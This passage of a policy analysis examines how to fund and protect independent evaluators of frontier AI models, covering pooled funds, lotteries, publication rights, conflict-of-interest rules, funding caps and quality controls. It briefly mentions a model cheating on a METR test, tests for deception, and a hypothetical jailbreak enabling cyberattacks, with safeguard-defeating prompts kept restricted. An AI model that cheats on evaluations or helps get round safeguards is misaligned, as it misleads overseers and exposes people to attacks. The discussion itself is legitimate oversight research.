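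Accreditation would probably attract the most pressure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that opponents have already attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Those ties raise a fair question about whether an evaluator might exaggerate danger, but they would also give an official a convenient reason to refuse accreditation to an evaluator whose findings had embarrassed a developer. Today, an evaluator that one funder rejects can apply to another. If the clearinghouse handled every required audit, losing accreditation would mean losing all of that work at once.

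Congress could reduce the danger by writing the grounds for refusal into law, allowing a quick appeal to a court, and having several authorities appoint the people who decide. The clearinghouse could also publish the results of each lottery, including which evaluators it excluded and why. Outsiders could then see if one firm never got the audits of a favoured developer.

Neutral assignment also doesn't ensure that the clearinghouse asks the right questions, and even an impartial auditor can give a dangerous model a clean report if nobody asked about the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change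 employers' behaviour much. To reduce this risk, part of the fee income could pay for tests that evaluators propose themselves.

### A federal laboratory run by a contractor

The government already pays for research by people it does not employ, through the federally funded research and development centres it sponsors and outside organisations manage. The California Institute of Technology, for example, manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes such a centre for the Commerce Department.

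Congress would appropriate the money, the department would set the laboratory's goals, and a contractor would hire the staff and run the research. The testing office would help oversee it. The main advantage is that a contractor could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers there earn at least five times the cap. Researchers might accept less than an AI company pays if they could publish their work.

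A small version with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's model for a larger one is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. Setting up a new centre takes about 18 months. The Commerce Department's existing centre, which works on cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice to the contract. If the department announced an AI laboratory in January 2027, the laboratory would probably open in mid-2028.

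Experts quoted in the proposal say that the best sponsors set only "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how". That would protect the choice of methods, but a sponsor that sets the subjects still has a good deal of influence. In the British survey of government contractors, control over the questions had the strongest association with favourable reports.

In practice, sponsors sometimes go further. The Energy Department began overseeing its laboratories more closely after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Agencies have also faced criticism for renewing contracts without seriously considering alternatives. A contractor that expects automatic renewal can be frank without fear of losing its contract, but it also has less reason to do good work.

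The laboratory's proposed mission is a bigger problem for independence. The laboratory would test AI models for security flaws and also help the department to promote American exports and negotiate on trade. The Federation of American Scientists presents this range of work as a strength, since the laboratory would serve the whole department. But staff who found a serious flaw in an American model would be working for a department that wanted it sold abroad. The design is better suited to building tests and classified work than to publishing independent judgements on American companies.

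The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who pays | Who distributes the money | Who matches evaluators to models | Where pressure can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct federal grants | Taxpayers | An agency | Usually the evaluators, within the agency's topics | Selection, cancellation and renewal |
| Compulsory fees | Industry | A public body or nonprofit | Depends on the law | Appointments to the board and approval of its budget |
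| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers, voluntarily | An independent nonprofit | The fund | Large contributors' threats to leave |
| Anthropic's framework | Government or an industry pool | Not specified | Developers, or a lottery in some cases | Official ratings of evaluators |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Accreditation and the scope of audits |
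| Contractor-run laboratory | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department | The laboratory, within the department's goals | The contract and the choice of subjects |

### One unwelcome finding under two designs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a simple jailbreak lets ordinary users carry out serious cyberattacks with a frontier model that several federal agencies recently bought. The developer disputes the finding, and the officials who approved the purchases would rather nobody published it.

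Under a direct grant, the agency could stop the finding at almost every stage without the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. The developer has no power over the grant, but it can complain to the agency or refuse the evaluator access to later versions of the model.

For the other design, suppose six developers pay equal shares into a fund run by a nonprofit with a board like PCORI's. The nonprofit accredits the evaluators and assigns them by lottery. The fund also pays a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests.

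| Stage | Who could stop the finding under a direct grant | Who could stop it under the pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The agency | The fund's board |
| Choosing the evaluator | The agency | Nobody, once the evaluator is in the lottery |
| Getting access | The developer, for an unreleased model | The developer, unless the law or the fund's rules require access |
| Doing the work | The agency, by delaying or cancelling payment | The fund's board, if the contract allows cancellation |
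| Publishing | The agency, if the grant requires its approval | The fund's board, if it keeps a right of approval |
| Future work | The agency, by refusing renewal | The fund's board, by withdrawing accreditation |

The developer whose model failed has much less power over the evaluator under the pooled fund than as a paying client. Suppose the evaluator has a $5 million budget and gets $4 million of it from the fund. If the developer stops contributing, the fund shrinks by a sixth and the evaluator loses about $670,000. Other evaluators lose money too, so they have a reason to object. If the evaluator would give up $500,000 to publish, as before, it would stay silent only if it thought publishing raised the chance of the developer leaving by more than 75 percentage points. If the $4 million were instead a direct grant from the developer, the threshold would be 12.5 points.

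The second evaluator also makes the finding harder to dismiss on technical grounds. If it reproduces the attack, the developer can still dispute how dangerous the attack is, but not whether it works.

If the fund's board withdrew the evaluator's accreditation, however, the evaluator would lose the whole $4 million, and the 12.5-point threshold would apply again. A pooled fund reduces pressure from individual developers but makes evaluators rely on the people who run the fund, so its protection depends on the rules for who appoints those people and when they can exclude an evaluator. If the Commerce Secretary could replace the board at will, the officials who bought the model would be almost as able to stop the finding as under a direct grant.

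## Rules that protect findings and research quality

An agency, a foundation or a pooled fund can suppress a finding if the evaluator's contract allows it, so the contract terms matter whoever pays. Six rules would help protect an evaluator's independence: a right to publish, full disclosure of funding, a cap on any one funder's share, multi-year funding, termination only for cause, and advisers appointed by several bodies. These rules would not fix a bad test, which needs other remedies.

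### A right to publish

The contract could give the funder and the developer a fixed period, such as 30 days, to read a draft report and point out trade secrets or security risks. After that, the evaluator could publish without anyone's approval. The deadline would keep the funder from delaying a report until the developer had replaced the model. Limiting the grounds for objection would keep the funder from deleting a conclusion because it was embarrassing. Under H.R. 9363, by contrast, publication is optional.

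More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter in September 2026 calling for similar terms when evaluators work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also calls for direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering result. The protection covers only retaliation by the companies under evaluation, though a government that funds the work can also retaliate.

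"Public safety" is probably the easiest of these grounds to abuse, because a funder can argue that almost any evidence of danger would help an attacker. The contract could require a written reason for each redaction and send disputes to an independent arbitrator. A reviewer could still miss a dangerous detail within the 30 days, and no one can retract it once it is published. An agency may also withhold more classified information from evaluators whose reports it cannot block.

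A right to publish findings does not help someone who is forbidden to test the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI system with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The company dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations. The paper concludes that such a clause in a federal agency's contract would conflict with emerging procurement rules, so an agency would have been in a stronger position. Congress could make these clauses unenforceable for everyone at almost no cost to taxpayers.

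### Disclosure of funding and other ties

Disclosure lets readers look for influence that the evaluator won't admit to or hasn't noticed. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which METR and SecureBio already use. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes.

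The AEF-1 checklist item on simultaneous employment covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer a month earlier, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer was still no. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that part of the checklist required.

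AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement because of it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

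Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes how closely donors and former staff connect the forum's members to the industry. His examples show that these ties exist but not that they changed any result, and readers need to know about the ties to judge whether they did.

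A better disclosure rule would cover the past four years, job offers, competitors and the main AI holdings of large donors. Some donors would refuse to give on those terms, and staff would lose some privacy. Disclosure also leaves the pressure from funders in place, because an evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one agency is just as dependent on that agency after disclosing it.

### A cap on any one funder's share

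A cap limits how much damage a funder can do by leaving. It also limits how much public money an evaluator can accept. If *c* is the cap and *P* is what the evaluator raises from everyone else, the largest grant it can take is

*cP* / (1 − *c*)

If federal money were capped at 25% of an evaluator's funding, an evaluator that raised $3 million elsewhere could accept at most $1 million from the government. A $20 million programme would therefore work only if its grantees raised $60 million from other sources, which is more than all the grants Epoch AI has listed since 2022. Most of that other money comes from foundations and developers, so the cap could push evaluators back to relying on the companies they test.

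A 40% cap would require only $30 million from other sources, but it would offer less protection. The evaluator with a $5 million budget would give up as much as $500,000 to publish a finding. If one funder provided 25% of its income, it would withhold the finding only if publication raised its chance of losing that money by more than 40 percentage points. If the funder provided 40%, an increase of more than 25 points would be enough.

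The cap would have to treat linked funders as one. The foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI has most of its board members in common with the company, so a grant from either should count towards the same limit. Two federal agencies are also linked, because both answer to the same president. Free computing power and model access should count at their market value, or a developer could avoid the cap by giving credits instead of cash. New evaluators would need an exemption for a few years, because most organisations start with one large funder.

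### Multi-year money and termination for cause

A three-year grant reduces the threat of non-renewal only if the agency sets aside all the money at the start. If the agency funds the grant one year at a time, it or Congress can still stop the funding after the first year.

The main drawbacks of setting the money aside are that a programme would support fewer evaluators for its first two years and could get stuck with a weak one. A $20 million programme could give $1 million each to 20 evaluators in its first year, or fully fund three-year grants for six. Six more such grants in each of the next two years would bring the total to 18 evaluators by the third year. Staggered renewal dates would also help, since no single official would then decide on every grant in the same month.

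Long grants offer little protection if the agency can cancel them at will, an arrangement that current federal grant terms encourage. A statute could let the agency cancel a grant only for fraud, misuse of money, a serious security breach or failure to do the work. The evaluator would get notice, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal to someone outside the agency, and payments would continue in the meantime. The same limits would have to cover suspensions, or an agency could freeze a grant instead of cancelling it.

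The government would sometimes pay for work it no longer needed, because AI changes quickly and a test that looked important in 2027 may be pointless by 2029. The agency and the evaluator could agree on a new subject, but the agency couldn't impose one. Officials who know they can't cancel a grant may also choose safer grantees, which would shift the pressure from cancellation to selection.

### Advisers from several bodies

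To protect the selection of research proposals, Congress could create a panel to rank them and suggest topics. The Comptroller General might appoint some members, the National Academy of Sciences others, and the leaders of both parties in Congress the rest, so that no single official could fill the panel with allies. For the ranking to affect the agency's decisions, the statute would also have to require the agency to follow it or explain publicly why it didn't.

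Panels like this are slow, and members appointed by party leaders may vote along party lines. The Constitution also bars Congress from appointing people to exercise executive power, so the panel could probably rank proposals but not award federal grants itself.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Another traditional safeguard is to bar the president from dismissing an official without good reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made this protection much harder to provide. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way, according to the law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had shielded the heads of independent agencies.

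Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power, so that voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do. Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Roberts accepted that some offices do not hold executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

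A new AI commission with protected members would therefore probably fail in court if it licensed auditors or suspended models. The law is less clear for a lower official, such as the director of CAISI, because the case concerned agency heads. A director who only ran tests would have a better claim to protection than one who also issued licences.

This is why some reformers want to put testing outside the executive branch. The Federation of American Scientists cites the ruling as a reason to rely on private auditors, and the Foundation for American Innovation prefers the Government Accountability Office or another body that answers to Congress. Under Roberts's reasoning, a congressional body could still test models and publish what it finds. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove, so the body could not suspend a dangerous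 model. An executive agency would have to act on the body's findings or publicly decline to.

After *Slaughter*, a law that protects a finding is more legally secure than one that protects an official's job, because the ruling does not cover grants or reports. Congress can still require an office to publish within 30 days and limit an agency's reasons for cancelling a grant. A president could dismiss the official who had to carry out those duties, but the replacement would have the same duties.

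### Why an independent evaluation can still be wrong

Many AI tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what their users think they measure. Ho and colleagues give the example of using a model's bar exam score as a stand-in for legal reasoning. Scores can also mislead if a model was trained on the questions or the questions have become too easy.

A score also depends on the whole system, not just the model. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a group on how to compare biological evaluations. It defines a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the instructions, tools, settings and safeguards around the model, and changing any of them can change the score. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model because only one of them gave it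 a web browser.

Even an accurate score may reveal little about how dangerous a system is. UK AISI reports that participants at a meeting of the international network of government testers noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluators struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. It would help if reports stated their purpose. Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators explain why they built a test, which risk it addresses and in what setting the result applies.

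Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

A valid, current finding may still change nothing. Miranda Bogen, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors.

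### Controls on quality

**Plans made in advance.** A preregistered plan for an AI evaluation should specify the model version, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as dangerous. Such a plan for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol could have included a rule for scoring cheating before anyone knew how much the choice would matter. That rule might have been wrong, so evaluators need to be able to depart from a plan if they disclose the change and report the results under both the original plan and the changed one.

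Publishing a plan early could help a developer prepare its model for the test. To avoid this, the evaluator can first publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from its file. Changing even one letter of the plan would produce a different code. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan has not changed.

**Replication.** A second evaluator can repeat the same test or test the same claim in another way. Exact repetition is the better check on an evaluator. To check a safety conclusion, it is better to use a different method, which the Frontier Model Forum values for showing whether the conclusion still holds. Both approaches require the developer to keep the tested version available, which a contract or statute would have to guarantee.

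A $20 million programme that could fund 36 staffed evaluations could instead fund 30 and repeat six of them. If a lottery picked the six, an evaluator responsible for five of the 30 would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one repeated. That would give evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but the programme would cover six fewer models or subjects.

**Peer review.** Reviewers would be most useful before the test begins, when they can still fix a bad question and don't know whom the result will embarrass. A second review of the finished report could then be quick and would mostly check whether the evaluator had followed the plan. Reviewers from statistics, medicine or computer security are less likely to be the evaluator's competitors or friends, though they would need help with the details of AI systems.

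**Published error rates.** An evaluator's error rates are how often it misses a real problem and how often it reports one that isn't there. Researchers could estimate both rates with the hidden test cases that Kalkar and colleagues propose, if they planted known flaws in some of the models.

Both rates matter because real dangers may be rare. If 10 of 200 models were dangerous, an evaluator that caught 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones would issue 28 warnings, 19 of them false. A developer could use those 19 to discredit the nine correct ones. A funder that wanted fewer embarrassing reports could also demand a lower false-alarm rate, which sounds like a demand for quality but usually means missing more real problems. Publishing both rates would reveal this trade-off. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the published rates could overstate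 the evaluator's accuracy.

**Accreditation.** ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers impartiality, staff competence, the validation of methods and the reporting of uncertainty. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory and lists the tests the laboratory is competent to run. Several public and private bodies in the United States accredit laboratories to this standard, so an evaluator rejected by one could apply to another.

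Accreditation works best when a field has settled methods, and AI evaluation has few. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. That year, NIST was still seeking comments on the outline of a proposed standard for AI testing. After NIST drafts the text, a private-sector committee must decide whether to propose it internationally, and an international subcommittee must then agree to take it up.

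For now, an accreditor could check that an evaluator keeps good records, protects secrets and employs qualified people, but could not certify that its test for deception works. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialties, which would at least stop a firm that is good at cybersecurity from presenting itself as an expert on biology. The paper also proposes a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modeled on the accounting oversight board. That board's recent troubles show how much such a body depends on who can dismiss its members.

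### When publication is dangerous

Most of these controls depend on outsiders seeing the work, and some of that work could help an attacker. According to UK AISI, government testers in the international network said that what to share is an open question, because openness about methods can make a dangerous capability easier to reproduce.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists three kinds of test for biological risk: benchmarks, red-teaming exercises, and uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting what such an evaluation tests, how the evaluators ran it and how the result affected decisions.

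A hypothetical uplift study shows how an evaluator could divide the material. The evaluator recruits 60 biology graduates who have never handled viruses and asks each to write a laboratory plan for a harmless organism that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. Half, chosen at random, may use only the internet, while the rest may also use a new model without its safety filters. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. Six of the 30 graduates without the model write a workable plan, compared with 15 of the 30 with it.

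The model therefore raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 53. The group without the model is essential for measuring this effect. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 RAND study in which biological attack plans made with AI assistance were no more viable than those made with internet access alone. Without that comparison, the model's fluent answers might have looked like proof of danger. Models have improved greatly since then, so the RAND result is weak evidence about current ones.

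| Material | Who could see it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, model version, settings, number of participants, funding and limits on access | Everyone | Anyone |
| Success rates, uncertainty and overall conclusion | Everyone | Anyone can redo the arithmetic; a second evaluator checks the data |
| Tasks and marking guide | The evaluator, a second evaluator and a few government biologists | The second evaluator marks a sample of plans again |
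| Transcripts and the steps where the model helped most | The same people and the developer's biosecurity staff | Biologists from a government that did not fund the study |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | The evaluator, the second evaluator and the developer | The second evaluator tries them again after the developer's repair |

Apollo Research already follows a similar principle by sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. The restricted material could stay in a secure room, where checkers could read it but not copy it. Each checker would then publish a short statement on whether the restricted evidence supports the public conclusion, including any disagreement. Different organizations should pay the checkers. The developer would prefer a low figure, the funding agency may have bought the model, and the first evaluator has a reputation to protect, so none of them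 should vouch for the evidence alone. Government Accountability Office staff with security clearances could also read the restricted material for Congress.

A government funder can also control findings by classifying them. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information produced for the government, so a federally funded study is easier to classify than a foundation-funded one. The order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders who can't see the material will struggle to prove that motive. A grant could specify in advance which parts of a study officials may restrict, and guarantee publication of the success rates and overall conclusion.

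Even the overall conclusion carries some risk, because it tells attackers which model to try. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the evaluator can wait a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, while the developer strengthens the safeguards, and then publish. That doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Publication would still warn hospitals, public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, which could start screening more carefully. The evaluator might reasonably brief those groups first and publish the conclusion a few weeks later, but the contract would need to set that date before anyone knew the result.
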